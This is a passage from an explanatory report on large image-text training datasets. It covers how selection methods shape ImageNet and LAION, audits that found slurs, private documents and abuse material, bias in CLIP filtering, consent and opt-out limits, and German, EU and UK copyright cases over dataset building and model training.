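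LAIONet's images are more varied than ImageNet's. In almost two-thirds of the classes, the CLIP vectors of LAIONet's images were significantly less alike than those of ImageNet's, and models tended to do worst in the classes where this difference was greatest. LAIONet's images do not seem to be harder in general, since CLIP's zero-shot accuracy differed by only about 2 points between the two datasets.

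Shirali and Hardt explain the difference by what the selection depended on. Let $X$ be an image, $T$ its text, and $S=1$ mean that the pair was selected. If selection uses only the text, then

$$p(X\mid T,S=1)=p(X\mid T)$$

When a program selects images by their text alone, the ones it selects are no more typical than others with the same text. If two photographs both have the text "our Burmese cat at home", the program cannot prefer the clearer one. People who see the pictures tend to agree on the clearer one, so selection by people makes the class more uniform.

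Three further tests support the argument. The ImageNetV2 version with the least agreement between workers was closest to LAIONet in variety, and stricter versions were closer to ImageNet. Some of the Flickr texts recovered for ImageNet images fit many other synsets better than their own, so those images were probably not selected for their text alone. When Shirali and Hardt looked up the closest LAION text for each recovered text, the matching images were more varied than ImageNet's in almost 70% of classes.

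The selection of LAIONet's images depended on the images as well as the text, because LAION-400M excludes every pair with a CLIP score below 0.3. This filter probably removed some unusual pictures, so the effect of human selection could be larger than measured. Wrong labels would instead inflate the measured effect, since mislabelled images make a class look more varied and lower every model's score. CLIP's similar accuracy on both datasets suggests that few labels are wrong, but CLIP has an advantage because it also helped to choose the images and texts.

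### Common and rare concepts

Web data has its own bias towards whatever people photograph and describe most. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how this affects models. For each of 4,029 concepts from 27 tests, they counted the training pairs in which the text mentioned the concept and an image-tagging program detected it in the image. They then compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

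On average, performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10}(\text{number of pairs})$$

Suppose $b$ is 8 percentage points and a model recognises a concept 40% of the time after 100 pairs. It would need 1,000 pairs to reach 48%, 10,000 to reach 56% and 100,000 to reach 64%. Each further 8-point gain takes ten times as many pairs, which is the "exponential data" in the paper's title.

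Over two-thirds of the concepts in the classification tests hardly appeared in the training data, relative to its size. Collections that differed greatly in size and filtering had similar gaps, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between their concept counts. Building another dataset from the same web is therefore unlikely to supply many pictures of what the first one lacked.

Udandarao and colleagues collected about 130,000 test images covering 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, and checked the labels by hand. CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on these images than on ImageNet.

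Rare concepts may also be harder for other reasons. Many people would struggle to tell a wormsnake from other small brown snakes, however many pictures they had seen, and the tagging program may miscount things that were rare in its own training data. The trend persists when the researchers remove the 50 million training images most similar to the tests, and it also appears in models trained on artificial pairs with a different mix of concepts, but neither check fully separates rarity from difficulty. Wang and colleagues' experiment on rare languages provides stronger evidence, because showing the same pairs more often raised accuracy.

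The trend is an average, so it does not determine exactly how much data each concept needs. As models improved, accuracy on rare concepts rose by roughly 1.6 points for each point gained on ImageNet, which narrowed the gap between the two. Better models can therefore make up for some of the missing data.

Combinations of concepts matter too. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measures how often two concepts $x$ and $y$ appear together compared with chance:

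$$\text{PMI}(x,y)=\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

If 1% of texts mention a dog and 1% mention snow, 0.01% would mention both by chance. If 0.1% actually mention both, the ratio of actual to expected is 10 and the PMI is positive. On artificial images of such combinations, a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M was 18 points more accurate when the PMI was high than when it was low. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.99, which is so high that it probably compares averages of many images. Larger models helped only a little.

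A model can still handle some combinations of objects that never appeared together in its training data. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested CLIP on such combinations and found that its success could be predicted from how often each object appeared separately.

### What human labels still add

By 2026, models trained on web pairs had nearly caught up with the best ImageNet-trained models on ImageNet itself. Kisel and colleagues tested both kinds on the 625 classes they had relabelled. With the original labels, EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's labels, scored 90.1%, and the web-trained SigLIP 2 scored 84.1% zero-shot. With the corrected labels, they scored 90.0% and 87.1%, which reduced EVA-02's lead from 6.0 percentage points to 2.9.

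As in the comparison with GPT-5.4, EVA-02's remaining lead over SigLIP 2 depends on whether the image's original label was correct. EVA-02 led by 96.4% to 92.6% on images where the original label was the only correct one, but SigLIP 2 led by 33.9% to 26.8% where the only correct label differed from the original. The two models differ in design and training, so their scores do not measure the exact value of the labels.

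DINOv3 models, trained without labels and mostly on Instagram images, have been tested on ImageNet both with and without its labelled training images. The largest model classified each test image using the labels of the 11 most similar training images. A smaller model, paired with a text encoder, received only the class names. The model using labelled images led by 3.2 points with the original labels (84.2% to 81.0%), but by only 0.6 points with the corrected ones (85.6% to 85.0%). More thorough training on the labels might have given it a larger advantage.

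Human labels probably add more in specialised subjects. Kisel and colleagues left most wildlife species out of the 625 classes because telling them apart takes expert knowledge, so their results provide little evidence about subjects where web captions are likely to be wrong or vague. A herpetologist's label can teach a model which species a photograph shows when the web caption is only "snake in our garden".

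## Harmful, private and missing content found by audits

Researchers audit image datasets by sampling or searching them for content that accuracy tests can't reveal, such as slurs, voyeuristic photographs and medical scans. In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) audited two older collections, Tiny Images and ImageNet.

Tiny Images took its class names from WordNet's nouns, which included racist and misogynistic slurs. Nearly 2,000 images were labelled with one racial slur, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, and other classes included "rape suspect" and "child molester". Whatever a search engine returned for these words became a labelled example, and the pictures often showed real people. The collection also held photographs taken up women's skirts without their consent.

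After The Register, a technology news site, contacted MIT in the summer of 2020, the dataset's makers took it offline, apologised and asked researchers to delete their copies. In a statement printed by The Next Web (2020), they blamed the automated collection procedure and said the collection was too large, and its images too small, for people to inspect reliably. That explains why nobody checked the images, but people could have checked the labels, since reading all 75,062 class names at five seconds each would take about 104 hours. Torralba later said the labels should have been checked manually, according to Biometric Update's *MIT AI training dataset pulled down for racist, sexist, vulgar labels*.

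### ImageNet's classes for people

The people who checked ImageNet's images were asked only whether each picture matched a definition, not whether the class should exist. The ImageNet team had dropped synsets whose WordNet definitions contained a warning such as "offensive" or "slur", but many offensive synsets had no such warning.

In 2018, Yang and colleagues, who included several of ImageNet's creators, began reviewing the 2,832 classes in its "person" branch, which held about 8% of ImageNet's images. Twelve graduate students flagged every class name that might cause offence. The Art Newspaper reports that 438 of the flagged classes were offensive in any context and 1,155 were "sensitive", meaning they could offend when applied to the wrong person. The sensitive classes included "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist". All twelve students came from one university department, and another group might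 have classified the names differently.

Crowd workers then rated how easily each remaining class brought a picture to mind, from 1 to 5. Yang and colleagues recommended against training models on classes that scored below 4.

| Result of the review | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe, but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 |

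The ratings do not always match what a photograph can show. "Daughter" scored 5.0, although nothing visible marks a woman as someone's daughter. "Cotter", a word for a Scottish peasant, scored 1.7, probably because few workers knew it.

ImageNet's voting rule still let pictures into classes that no picture can represent. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the number of candidates and people's tendency to answer yes. If each worker has a 30% chance of accepting a doubtful picture of a "policyholder", and a picture needs five yes votes in a row, its chance of passing is $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%. At that rate, about 24 of 10,000 candidates would pass.

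A model can then learn whatever those pictures have in common. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on 143 of the safe classes. One class, "ancient", was defined as a person who lived in ancient times. The classifier was right 89% of the time on this class because many of its pictures showed old artefacts. Workers had apparently accepted these pictures without reading the definition.

Yang and colleagues write in their own account of the review that the team had disabled downloads of the full collection in January 2019. That September, the artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford drew wide attention to the problem with ImageNet Roulette, a website that applied ImageNet's person classes to visitors' photographs. ImageNet (2021) announced the removal of 2,702 classes, 28 more than the total of the table's first two rows, and did not explain the difference. The 1,000 classes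 used in the challenge did not change.

### People who happen to be in the picture

People remain in a dataset after its classes for people are deleted, because they also appear in photographs of dogs, bicycles and swimwear. Prabhu and Birhane ran face detectors over the challenge's training and validation images and found faces in 83,436 of them. They also used a program to score images for sexual content, and the scores pointed them to five classes of clothing, including "bikini" and "miniskirt". They searched these classes by hand and found 62 images that were pornographic, showed exposed private parts, or appeared to be voyeuristic shots taken on beaches or up skirts.

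Prabhu and Birhane could identify some of the women, including teachers and medical professionals, with a reverse image search, which finds other copies of a picture or face online. Crowd workers who accepted these images may have followed their instructions exactly, because an up-skirt photograph does contain a miniskirt. Prabhu and Birhane argue that an explicit instruction to reject such pictures could have kept them out.

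In 2021 the ImageNet team released a version of the challenge data with blurred faces. It hides the faces of 562,000 people in about a quarter of a million images, according to VentureBeat's *ImageNet creators find blurring faces for privacy has a minimal impact*. That is about three times as many images as Prabhu and Birhane's detectors had found faces in, so the count depends heavily on the detection method. The team reported that models trained on the blurred images lost only a little accuracy. People with blurred faces may still be recognisable from their clothes or surroundings.

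### Hateful text in LAION's datasets

*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) examined whether a larger web dataset contains a larger share of hateful text. It compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. The researchers drew 100,000 texts from each file in the two datasets, for a total of 3.2 million from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger.

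A language program called pysentimiento gave each text three scores between 0 and 1, for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. Targeted speech is aimed at a particular person or group. For a chosen threshold $P$, the researchers defined the hate content rate as

$$\text{HCR}(P)=100\times\frac{\text{number of texts scoring above }P}{\text{number of texts checked}}$$

Hateful speech was the most common of the three kinds, at up to 0.6% of texts in LAION-400M and 0.7% in LAION-2B-en. The larger dataset had a higher rate of all three at every threshold. Birhane and colleagues reported an overall relative increase of nearly 12%, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point. The number of hateful texts grew far more because the dataset itself grew. At the highest rates, it would have risen from about 2.5 million to about 16 million.

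The comparison doesn't prove that size caused the higher rate. Birhane and colleagues note that LAION had also lowered its CLIP cut-off and that the larger dataset may draw on worse parts of Common Crawl. The scores also come from a program trained to detect racism and misogyny, and people would not always agree with it. For example, a political headline about government spending on "illegal immigrants" scored 0.90 for hate but only 0.02 for targeting anyone.

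The audit also tested whether filtering with LAION's tags for unsafe images could remove hateful text. Filtering removed some of it, but traces remained even with strict settings. The tags are based on the image alone, so an ordinary portrait with a racist caption can pass the filter.

Duplicates make some of these problems worse. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), a related audit, cites a finding that nearly 30% of LAION-2B-en, about 700 million pairs, are duplicates. Image generators can memorise pictures that appear many times in their training data and reproduce them almost exactly, which is particularly serious if the pictures are private.

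### Child sexual abuse material and Re-LAION-5B

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, reported 3,226 entries in LAION-5B that he suspected of leading to child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them. About one entry in 1.8 million was suspected, so a random sample of a million entries would probably have contained none.

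*Who's in and who's out?* describes several techniques that Thiel used to search for abuse images. One was to compare hashes of the dataset's images with hashes of known abuse images, which can be done without looking at the pictures. Hash lists contain only images that investigators have already found, so the dataset may contain more abuse images than this method detects. LAION's detector had failed to tag some of the abuse images as unsafe, so users who filtered by its tags could still have downloaded them.

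After withdrawing the dataset, LAION compared its links and image hashes with lists from child protection organisations, including the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. It reported removing 2,236 links, including the 1,008 confirmed ones, to make the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. Many of the removed links were probably dead by then. LAION also released a stricter version without most of the other sexual material.

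This cleaning dealt with known abuse images but could not guarantee that no others remained. Other sexual material remained in CommonPool even though its makers had used automatic filters on both text and images. *Who's in and who's out?* checked the source websites of about 400,000 of the pool's pairs. About 1% came from sites that the internet company Cloudflare classifies as pornographic, violent or extremist, which suggests about 130 million such pairs in the full pool. Many of these may be harmless, but the researchers judged the text of 211 of the sampled pairs to be sexually explicit. At that rate, the full pool would contain nearly 7 million explicit texts.

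### Identity documents, résumés and faces in CommonPool

For their 2025 privacy audit, Hong and colleagues searched their random sample of 12.8 million pairs, a thousandth of the full pool. One program extracted text from the images, and another searched that text and the captions for names, addresses and identity numbers. The second program flagged 1.3 million captions as containing a name, but many of its results were wrong. For example, it labelled random strings of digits as account numbers. The researchers therefore counted only items they had inspected themselves.

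An audit of CommonPool found credit cards with security codes, driving licences, passports, social security numbers, and a photograph of an unconscious child in hospital with a caption giving the child's full name and condition. One social security number appeared in a military document that its owner had apparently posted on social media. CommonPool linked to a copy on another website, so deleting the original post would not have removed the document from the dataset.

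To find résumés, the researchers searched for words such as "curriculum vitae" and could download 3,634 of the matching images. Of these, 805 were legible and not obviously fake. They confirmed that 168 belonged to real people by finding an online profile or news article that matched the name and at least three other details, such as a job title and a graduation year. Two-thirds of the 168 included a postal address, and some listed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of children.

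To protect people, CommonPool's makers ran a free face detector, SCRFD, over the pool and published the position of every face it found, so that the download program could blur the faces. Users can turn the blurring off, and they can also use the published positions to cut the faces out.

Hong and colleagues tested the SCRFD face detector on 100,000 random images by comparing it with Amazon's commercial detector. In 1,445 images, Amazon's detector found a face and SCRFD found none. The researchers looked at all of these and confirmed a human face in 854; the rest were drawings or false alarms. Amazon's detector had found faces in about 19,000 images, so SCRFD missed roughly one in twenty. Most of the missed faces were tiny, covering less than 400 pixels (about 20 by 20), and the people would be hard to recognise from the face alone. But 52 of the images came with a name, and 48 clearly showed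 a young child.

Some personal information was stored in the image files. Cameras and phones can record where and when a picture was taken, and CommonPool's download program extracts this record. About 102,000 images in the sample had location data. In a check of 5,000 of them, 28.6% had precise coordinates, and about 6% of those also had a full name. If the sample is typical, about 29 million images in the full pool include the exact location where they were taken.

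### How a small sample supports a large estimate

From the 854 missed faces, Hong and colleagues estimated that CommonPool contains at least 100 million images with an unblurred human face. The full pool is 128,000 times as large as their sample of 100,000, so the central estimate is

$$854\times128{,}000\approx109\text{ million}$$

Another random sample would have given a slightly different count. For something rare, the typical variation is about the square root of the count, here $\sqrt{854}\approx29$. A 95% range normally extends about two of these steps on each side. Hong and colleagues made their ranges wider because they were making several estimates at once, and their published figures correspond to about 2.5 steps:

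$$(854\pm2.5\times29.2)\times128{,}000\approx100\text{ to }119\text{ million}$$

The same calculation for the 168 résumés, with a factor of 1,000, gives 136,000 to 200,000 in the full pool.

The precision of these estimates depends mainly on how many examples the researchers find, and hardly at all on the share of the pool they examine. The face estimate has a margin of error of about 9%, although the researchers looked at fewer than one image in 100,000. The résumé estimate used a sample 128 times as large, but its margin is 19% because the sample contained only 168 examples.

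These ranges account only for sampling error. Both estimates are probably too low because they omit faces that both detectors missed and résumés in languages other than English. The 136,000 also counts only résumés whose owners the researchers could find online. Scaling up all 805 legible résumés gives about 800,000, though some of those may describe invented people.

### Audits from 2026

Sampling works poorly for rarer items, so Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Image Datasets*, searched all of LAION-400M for pregnancy ultrasounds. Parents often post these scans to announce a pregnancy to family and friends, and the scans may show the mother's name, the hospital, the date and signs of a health problem in the fetus.

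The researchers found 833 pregnancy ultrasounds in the dataset. A random sample of 100,000 images would most likely have contained none, so they wrote 100 descriptions, chose 22 example images, and searched for pictures with similar CLIP vectors. They also trained classifiers on CLIP vectors, using plain scans and scans in party invitations and family photographs as positive examples, and ultrasounds of other parts of the body as difficult negative ones.

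Text-recognition programs detected thousands of names, places, dates and phone numbers in these scans. Some scans contained enough of these details for someone to identify or impersonate the mother. Lohanimit and colleagues argue that the harm comes from the change of setting, because a parent who shows a scan to friends does not expect it to become training data, even if the post was public.

Captions written by models can also expose private details by copying them from the image into searchable text. Blurring a face in the image would not remove a name from the caption. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) accompanies a release of such captions and warns that the captioning model transcribes any legible writing, including names and contact details. The release leaves the captions unedited so that users can apply their own filters.

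Aubin and colleagues did not blur faces in MONET, but they published the faces' positions so that users could blur them or leave those images out. They also used a model to estimate the gender, age, skin tone and cultural origin of the people in each image, and warn that these estimates are meant for statistics about the whole dataset, not as facts about individuals.

### Whom the CLIP filter leaves out

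Removing images can also do harm if it excludes some groups more than others, since models usually perform worse on what is rare in their training data. *Who's in and who's out?* measured this exclusion for the filter that keeps the 30% of CommonPool with the highest CLIP scores. CommonPool doesn't record who is in a picture, so the researchers estimated it from words in the captions, Amazon's face analysis and website addresses. To estimate race, they compared CLIP's vectors for faces with its vectors for photographs of people who had stated their own race.

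| Pairs | Share kept by the filter |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 30% |
| English text | 48% |
| Text in other languages | about 20% |
| One face, classified as male | about 29% |
| One face, classified as female | about 25% |
| Face grouped with Black men | 35% |
| Face grouped with Black women | 29% |
| Caption with "woman" or "women" | 61% |

The figure for other languages is derived from English's 35.5% share of the texts. The figures for male and female faces are derived from the published gap of 3.8 percentage points and the change in the ratio between them. There were 42% more images of men than of women before filtering, and 64% more afterwards. The paper calls this "exclusion amplification" because a group that was already smaller loses a larger share of its images.

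The filter's results also varied by age. It kept fewer pictures of older women than of older men, but fewer pictures of boys than of girls. Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed much less often than captions that mentioned other identities. The filter generally kept a smaller share of pictures from websites with non-Western country domains than from those with Western ones. OpenAI trained CLIP mostly on English text, which explains part of this regional gap, but a smaller gap remained in some comparisons limited to English captions.

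The filter also favoured stereotyped combinations of words. Captions with "technology" or "career" were more likely to pass if they also mentioned men, and those with "queen" or "girl" if they also mentioned women.

Some results do not fit the pattern of exclusion amplification. The filter kept a smaller share of White faces than of Latino or Black faces, even though White faces made up two-thirds of the faces that the researchers could group by race. Only Asian faces had a lower rate. Captions that mention women passed at twice the average rate, while images of women passed less often than images of men. A caption that mentions a person probably describes its image better than typical alt-text does, so the two measures cover different kinds of image-caption pairs.

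The audit also can't show that CLIP would score two otherwise identical image-text pairs differently because of who is in them. Some groups may appear more often on websites with poor alt-text, in which case even an unbiased filter would discard more of their images. A model trained on the filtered data would still have fewer images of those groups to learn from. Wang and colleagues' experiments support this concern, since CLIP filtering made models much worse at identifying where household items were photographed.

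Attempts to remove harmful content can also exclude people. Earlier research found that programs for detecting hate speech are more likely to flag text written by African Americans. CommonPool's makers used a similar program before any CLIP filtering, and the audit did not measure whom that step excluded.

### Whether open datasets get too much of the blame

Nearly all of these findings concern datasets that anyone can download. Birhane and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot audit the unreleased training data behind models such as ALIGN and CLIP. The lack of scandals about those collections is therefore no evidence that they are cleaner. They also came from web pages, and for ALIGN, Google's team skipped most of the cleaning it had applied to Conceptual Captions.

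There is little direct evidence about what private collections contain. Prabhu and Birhane found photographs of children used without consent in Google's public Open Images dataset, and suggested that the private JFT-300M probably has similar problems. But Open Images consists of Flickr photographs, while JFT-300M draws on the wider web, so the contents of one are weak evidence about the contents of the other. A company may also have removed more material than LAION's volunteers had the resources to remove, but outsiders could not confirm this.

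Publishing a dataset also creates risks, as critics of open datasets point out. By the time of Hong and colleagues' audit, the DataComp datasets, including CommonPool, had been downloaded about 2.2 million times. Every user of CommonPool receives links to the passports and résumés, whereas a private collection exposes such documents to fewer people.

Hong and colleagues worry that audits like theirs could make developers more secretive, since publishing data lets critics and lawyers examine it. But they add that companies were already disclosing little about their training data. Openness has also led to corrections. Thiel could search LAION-5B because its links were public, and LAION could then remove the links he had identified. Nobody outside Google could search ALIGN's 1.8 billion pairs in the same way.

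## Consent, licences, documentation and removal

Several parties can have a say over the use of one picture in a dataset. Hong and colleagues distinguish the person in the picture, the copyright owner, the uploader and the website operator. For a wedding photograph, these could be the couple, the photographer, an assistant at the photographer's studio and a web-hosting company. The couple agreed to be photographed, but the assistant can upload the picture to advertise the studio without telling them.

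The makers of ImageNet, LAION-5B and CommonPool did not ask any of these people. ImageNet's makers said they did not own the pictures, and they let researchers use them only for non-commercial research and teaching.

| Dataset | Who can say where an image came from | Whether its owner agreed | How to take it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Its makers, who recorded web addresses | Nobody asked | The makers can delete it from the official copy |
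| LAION-5B | Anyone, from the address in the index | Nobody asked | LAION can delete the entry, or the website can take the image down |
| CommonPool | Anyone, from the address in the index | Nobody asked | As for LAION-5B, and the platform that hosts the index offers a removal tool |
| An undisclosed company dataset | Only the company | The company may have licences for some images | Only the company can remove it, and outsiders cannot check that it did |

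The web datasets record the origin of images better than the older ones, since every entry has a web address. But the address only shows where a program found the picture. If a fan site copied it from a photographer's portfolio, the index lists the fan site.

The owner of a picture usually can't find out whether it is in a private collection. Some companies pay for images, as OpenAI did when it licensed pictures from the stock agency Shutterstock, but outsiders can't tell what share of the training data such agreements cover. The developers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen disclosed that they had trained these image generators on parts of LAION-5B, an open dataset. But companies often don't name their data, so Hong and colleagues could not determine whether any popular commercial model had trained on CommonPool, another open dataset.

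### Datasheets

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, modelled on the documents that manufacturers supply with electronic components. The dataset's creators answer a standard list of questions about why they built it, what it contains, how they collected it, what it is suitable for and who will maintain it. Some questions are about consent, such as whether the people in the data agreed to its use and whether they can later withdraw their consent.

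In CommonPool's datasheet, Gadre and colleagues warn that, because of the dataset's size and sources, "it is highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset", including information that identifies people. The warning was correct but too general to act on. A user might expect a few phone numbers rather than the passports and résumés that the later audit found.

Makers can also state how they want people to use a dataset, but they have little power to enforce their wishes. Gadre and colleagues meant CommonPool for academic research and do not condone training deployed models on it, yet they released the index under the Creative Commons licence CC BY 4.0, which allows commercial use. On the project's GitHub page, some users mention downloading the data for a company, though possibly for research. LAION's team advised against using LAION-5B in deployed systems without careful study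 of the resulting models, and millions of people now use image generators trained on it.

CommonPool's licence covers only the table of image addresses and texts. Gadre and colleagues could not license the photographs because they belong to other people, so anyone who downloads them needs another legal basis for copying them.

### Opt-outs and robots.txt

Hugging Face, which hosts CommonPool's index, works with the company Spawning AI. Spawning AI's tool lets people search the dataset and ask for their own material to be removed. Hong and colleagues doubt that this amounts to meaningful consent, because people first have to know or suspect that they are in the dataset. A patient whose scan a clinic posted online, for example, has no reason to look, and even someone who looks may not find a picture whose caption doesn't mention them.

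LAION's team argued that its search tool, CLIP retrieval, would help people find their pictures and have them taken down. It could also help a stalker gather pictures of someone. The website that offered the tool is no longer accessible, but anyone with enough technical skill can still run the program.

Website owners have another option, which is to give crawlers instructions in a text file called robots.txt. A photographer who wants to keep Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, off an entire site can write:

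```
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

Common Crawl follows websites' instructions to crawlers, but nothing technical stops other crawlers from ignoring them. The instructions also apply only to future visits. CommonPool's image addresses come from web snapshots taken between 2014 and 2022, before many websites began restricting AI crawlers in 2023.

Suppose Common Crawl recorded a photographer's portfolio in 2020, and the photographer added the two lines above in 2023. The 2020 snapshot still contains the picture's address, and so does CommonPool. When a user downloads the dataset, the program requests the picture directly from that address. According to one of its developers, the program does not check a site's current robots.txt file, for practical reasons. It does respect a tag that forbids the use of an individual image, but a photographer who has already closed the whole site to crawlers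 may see no need to tag each picture.

Taking the picture down works better, because the address then stops leading to it. But a copy on another website stays in the index, as with the social security number in CommonPool, and that site's robots.txt file applies to the copy.

### What remains after deletion

When LAION's team received a request to remove someone's leaked medical records, one member replied that the website hosting them was responsible, because LAION was "not hosting any of these images". Removing the records from the website would stop later users of LAION's index from downloading them. Deleting the index entry would also have helped, because the index would no longer have directed people to the records while the website was slow to act.

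Neither step affects copies that people already have. Earlier users may have the old index, the images or both, and the dataset's makers cannot delete those copies. Users downloaded the DataComp datasets half a million times in October 2024 alone. That figure counts downloads rather than people, but it gives some idea of how many users a recall notice would have to reach.

Deleting an image doesn't change models that have already trained on it either. Training on an image slightly adjusts millions of numbers that other images also adjust, so the model has no separate entry for that image to delete. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the image. For one of DataComp's largest models, that would take about 41,000 chip-hours, and developers are unlikely to do that for a single request. In most cases the trained model can't reproduce the image, but researchers have recovered some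 memorised images from Stable Diffusion and Imagen by prompting them with the original captions.

Hong and colleagues therefore argue for dealing with personal information in the dataset before it spreads to many models. This advice is too late for a dataset already downloaded millions of times, but it is a good reason to search new datasets for personal information before releasing them.

### Kneschke v. LAION

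In April 2023, German stock photographer Robert Kneschke found many of his pictures in a LAION dataset and asked LAION to remove them. According to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024), LAION replied that it kept only links to publicly available images. However, LAION had temporarily downloaded the images to build the dataset, and Kneschke sued over one of those copies.

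CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) reprints the facts from a court press release. In the second half of 2021, LAION's software downloaded a preview of Kneschke's photograph from a stock agency's website and checked whether the image matched its description. The website prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

German copyright law has two exceptions that allow copying for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital works to obtain information such as patterns and trends:

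- Section 44b applies to anyone with lawful access to a work, unless the copyright owner has reserved the right to such uses. For works online, the reservation has to be machine-readable.
- Section 60d applies to research organisations that copy works for scientific research. They do not have to follow the owner's reservation.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the case in September 2024, relying on the research exception. According to the English text of the ruling in Pesch's *The case of LAION* (2025), the court held that making a dataset to give away for free is non-commercial, even if companies later use it. The court left open whether Section 44b also applied.

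Hamburg's higher regional court rejected Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 and held that both exceptions applied. The court's press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), explains that the agency's reservation counted as Kneschke's own because he had used the agency to sell his pictures. But the court did not accept that the reservation was machine-readable, as the law requires, because Kneschke had not shown that a program could have interpreted a notice in ordinary language in 2021. The same notice might meet that requirement for a dataset built today, since language models can now interpret it.

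A robots.txt file is more likely to count as a valid reservation because it has always been meant for programs to read. Hong and colleagues describe robots.txt as not legally enforceable, but under Section 44b a valid reservation removes the permission to copy. A reservation would not have helped Kneschke against the research exception. On that exception, the appeal court found that building the dataset was applied research and that no company had decisive influence over LAION. A company building a dataset for its own products would normally have to rely on Section 44b and respect reservations.

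The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for such cases, heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. According to *Datensatz für KI-Training*, an AFP report of the hearing published by Unternehmen-Heute, the parties disputed whether LAION had mined data at all. Kneschke's lawyer argued that mining means analysing large amounts of data, while LAION had compared one image at a time with one text. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining because it produced the information that a text and an image matched.

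LAION's argument fits the wording of the law better, since Section 44b explicitly includes the analysis of a single work. Kneschke's argument also has some merit, because the law lists patterns, trends and correlations as examples of what mining finds, and a single match hardly counts as a trend. The presiding judge confirmed that the download was a copy and said the court might have to refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice, because the German rules implement an EU directive. The court is due to announce its decision on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

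The case concerns only the creation of the dataset. The appeal court held that checking whether the image and text matched was itself data mining, so it did not need to decide whether training a model also counts as data mining. A victory for LAION would therefore not establish that companies may train image generators on the pictures LAION links to.

### Training and trained models in court

In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians. The case went to appeal. According to an editorial summary of the ruling in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's public database of laws and judgments, Section 44b covers copies made to assemble training data but not copies made while training the model. On that view, the download that Kneschke objected to could be lawful while training on the same photograph infringes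 copyright.

In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) takes a broader view of the EU exception behind Section 44b. He was advising the EU's Court of Justice on a Hungarian publisher's case against Google over its Gemini chatbot. He concludes that training involves copying protected works but that the exception usually permits it. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EuGH-Gutachten* that developers must have lawful access to the works, so they may not take them from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites.

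The opinion, from 3 November 2026, is not binding, although the court often follows such advice. The court may leave the questions about training undecided. Szpunar considers them hypothetical, because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, and he gives his view on them only for completeness.

Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in London, alleging that it had used millions of photographs without permission. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim over downloading and training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain, so the High Court's judgment of November 2025 did not decide whether either was lawful. The location could have mattered a great deal because British law has a data-mining exception only for non-commercial research.

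The judge did decide the narrower question of whether offering the finished model in Britain amounted to dealing in an illegal copy of Getty's pictures. She ruled that it did not, because the model does not store the pictures. Getty won only a limited part of its trade mark claim, over generated images that imitated its watermarks. The judge later allowed Getty to appeal on the copyright question.

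A Munich court reached the opposite conclusion about a trained model in GEMA's claim against the music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court treated the model as a copy because people could get the original songs back out of it. The court compared this to a JPEG, which stores a picture with some loss of detail. If that reasoning applies to images, an owner would have to show that the model can reproduce the particular photograph, not only that training on it slightly changed the model's parameters.

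### The EU's public summary of training content

An owner can't bring any of these cases without knowing that a developer used the work. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this by requiring developers of general-purpose models, which include large image generators, to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. They must also have a policy for respecting copyright owners' machine-readable reservations of rights. The rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

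Under the European Commission's template for the summary, developers have to name the large public datasets they used and describe their other sources, including licensed data and web crawls. A developer who trained on LAION-5B would therefore normally have to name it. Developers also have to list the top 10% of the internet domains they crawled, ranked by the amount of content taken, though the requirement is lighter for small companies.

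Most photographers won't be able to tell from the list whether a company used their pictures. A company that took content from 2 million domains would name 200,000 of them, and a photographer's small portfolio site would probably be among the other 1.8 million. Even if the site is listed, the list doesn't show which pictures the company used. The duty to produce a summary applies to model developers, so an organisation that only builds and publishes a dataset does not have to produce one.

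### GPIC: a dataset of licensed images

Dataset builders can avoid much of the copyright uncertainty by taking only images whose licences allow reuse. *GPIC* (Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues, 2026) describes a large collection built this way for training and testing image generators. The team, including Fei-Fei Li, who led ImageNet, released the collection in May 2026.

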